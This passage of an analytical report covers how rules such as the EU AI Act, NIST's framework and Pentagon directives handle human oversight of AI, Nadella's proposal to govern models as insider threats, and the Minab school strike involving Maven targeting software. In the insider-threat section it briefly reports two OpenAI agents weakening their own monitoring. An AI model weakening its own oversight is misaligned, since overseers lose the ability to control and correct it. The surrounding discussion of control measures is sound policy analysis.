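Calibrated trust depends on the first of these abilities, which the provider only has to make possible. Article 14 does not require a test of whether officers have this ability or use the flags better because of it.

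The clause on automation bias covers overreliance but not disuse. An officer who rejected nine out of every ten correct flags would be using the override power that the provider must supply. Making people aware of overreliance may not reduce it much. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, warnings that the AI could be wrong did not stop people from following its wrong verdicts.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, but has no control over how much radio traffic the officer handles or what happens to officers who reject too many flags.

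The coastguard does control those things, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists its duties. The coastguard must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

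This is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring a sound organisation. An inspector could check training records, job descriptions and rosters. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume an organisational chart proves they have met the oversight duty. A chart shows who may override the system, but not whether they do. The Polish job centre clerks had that authority but hardly ever used it.

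If the logs record what officers decided, the coastguard could use them to calculate how much more often officers accept correct flags than incorrect ones. But the Act doesn't require that calculation. A log of flags might not include an officer's decision to ignore one, and incident reports cover only the failures that someone notices.

The Act has a firmer rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where the law considers this disproportionate. The rule doesn't rely on either person trusting the system the right amount, but its value depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent,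 both will confirm only 1% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when both look at the same two blurred photographs, both will confirm 5.5%.

None of these duties applied yet in early December 2026. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment the EU published in July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

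### The US standards framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. An organisation that follows it defines who does what when people and AI systems work together, assesses whether operators are proficient with the system, and documents how oversight works.

The NIST framework has an appendix on human-AI interaction, which discusses how people and AI can amplify each other's biases, and how they can complement each other if an organisation accounts for these effects when setting up a team. This is closer to the research on teams than anything in Articles 14 and 26. But NIST leaves the choice of measures to each organisation and does not enforce the framework. One coastguard could follow it by checking every month which flags its officers accept, and another by giving them a short quiz once a year.

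### US defence guidance

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, contrasts this phrase with the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. The 2023 version of the directive also calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do in realistic conditions. An inspector could confirm that the review and the training took place, but would have no figure for how much judgement is appropriate.

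The directive also leaves out much of the software that helps people choose targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or set specific protocols for testing it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

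The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The memorandum, dated 5 June, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It covers the people who use these systems mainly through a training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations. It also makes commanders accountable, but that clause concerns censorship, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, not the choice of targets.

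A separate doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and has not published, covers responsibility for targets. NDTV reports that it makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. It also cautions the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Yet it anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which is supervisory control.

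| Rule | Who must act | What an inspector could check | Required measure of reliance, cooperation or team results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Design and instructions | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Training records, logs, monitoring | None, apart from reporting serious incidents |
| NIST framework | Organisations that choose to adopt it | Their own policies and assessments | None specified |
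| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Pentagon officials, commanders and operators | Weapon reviews and training | No set measure |
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Test methods and curriculum | None |
| Targeting doctrine | Commanders | Very little from outside | None reported |

### Treating the model as an insider

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat a powerful model as they would an employee with access to important systems. This approach depends much less on what users think of the model. According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks'*, Nadella argues that any capable insider can make mistakes or be compromised, even without meaning any harm.

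NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven principles. Applied to the coastguard, they would let the drone software steer drones but not change its own permissions or edit the record of its actions. A separate model or mechanism would check any recommendation with serious consequences. The officer could stop the software mid-task, and outside auditors could examine it. The coastguard would keep testing the whole arrangement and tell those affected when it failed. Nadella wrote that the most trustworthy system would be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least", according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An 'Insider Risk'*.

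Unlike training, limits on authority work even when an officer's trust is badly wrong. If the software can move only one of six drones without approval, a single bad order reduces search coverage by at most a sixth, however much the officer trusts the software. Such limits also suit the two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, because their reading of the instructions would have mattered much less if they had lacked permission to change it.

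One Pentagon rule already works partly this way. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to anything critical for security or safety, and teams must record which models they used. An inspector can check for these approvals without asking what the developer thinks of AI, though an approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code carefully.

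That weakness applies to approvals in general. Suppose the drone software asks the officer to approve 200 moves a night, and two of them are bad. An officer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time, much like someone who ignores an alarm that is nearly always false. The coastguard has limited what the software can do alone, but it again relies on the officer's attention to catch bad moves.

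Permissions also don't help the officer decide whether to believe a flag. A model with no authority can still give bad advice to someone with a lot of it. A second model can check the advice only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and Nadella accepts that using several models can't remove every risk. The principles don't settle which station should get a drone, either.

Nadella's essay is a non-binding proposal. Mijares Torres (2026) notes in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* that Microsoft also supplies AI models and infrastructure to other companies. Microsoft could therefore profit if customers buy more controls.

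### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156, including 120 children.

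The Pentagon has not published its findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an investigation in March and promised to share the truth once it was known (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). US lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but it was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

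A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Its report is not binding (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Most of what is publicly known about AI's role comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to reporters, so the account may be incomplete or wrong.

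Those officials said US Central Command prepared its targets with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data. The table groups the failures they reported by whether better-calibrated trust in Maven could have helped.

| Reported failure | Could better calibration have helped? |
|---|---|
| Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence | Yes, directly |
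| The site still had its old classification as a military facility | Only if doubt led someone to check |
| An analyst's 2019 note about changes to the site was in a separate system | Very little |
| Planners had to finalise targets quickly | No |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | No |

Staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence were mistaken about what Lee and See call its purpose. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Staff may still have overtrusted the software, since people can expect it to do something its maker never promised. The officials did not know where the expectation came from. Training on what Maven did and did not check could have corrected it, but nobody has shown that such training would have prevented the strike.

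Someone who doubted the classification could have found good evidence against it. Commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls in 2018. But checking would have taken time, and more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is 25 hours each for twenty analysts or more than 12 working weeks for one. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it. The officials said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school.

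Press accounts also mention ignored warnings, but the analyst's note may be a different problem, because it was in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting. Being sceptical of the software doesn't help planners weigh a warning they never receive. Connecting the two systems would have been the organisation's job, like showing branch managers the log of known faults in the Post Office's Horizon software.

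The AI Act excludes military uses, so it would not have applied even if its duties had been in force in the US. Article 26's rules on input data and support for overseers are relevant to more of the reported failures than Article 14's clause on automation bias. Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, but Maven helped people select targets. The revised targeting doctrine's warning about over-reliance came in April, after the strike.

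Under Nadella's principles, a recommendation this serious would have needed an independent check. A second model that read the same database would probably have repeated the old classification. An automatic comparison with public maps, which targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, would have added separate evidence. The ability to stop the system mid-task would have helped only if someone had noticed the error.

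Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff who now expect Maven to flag stale data are therefore partly right, but they still need to know how much it misses. Otherwise, the new functions could lead them to check less than before.

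Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends more on whether anyone checks the answer afterwards than on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Militaries that don't assess the effects of their AI-assisted operations can't tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. The Pentagon's investigation is one such check, but until it is published, people who train operators elsewhere have to rely on press reports.
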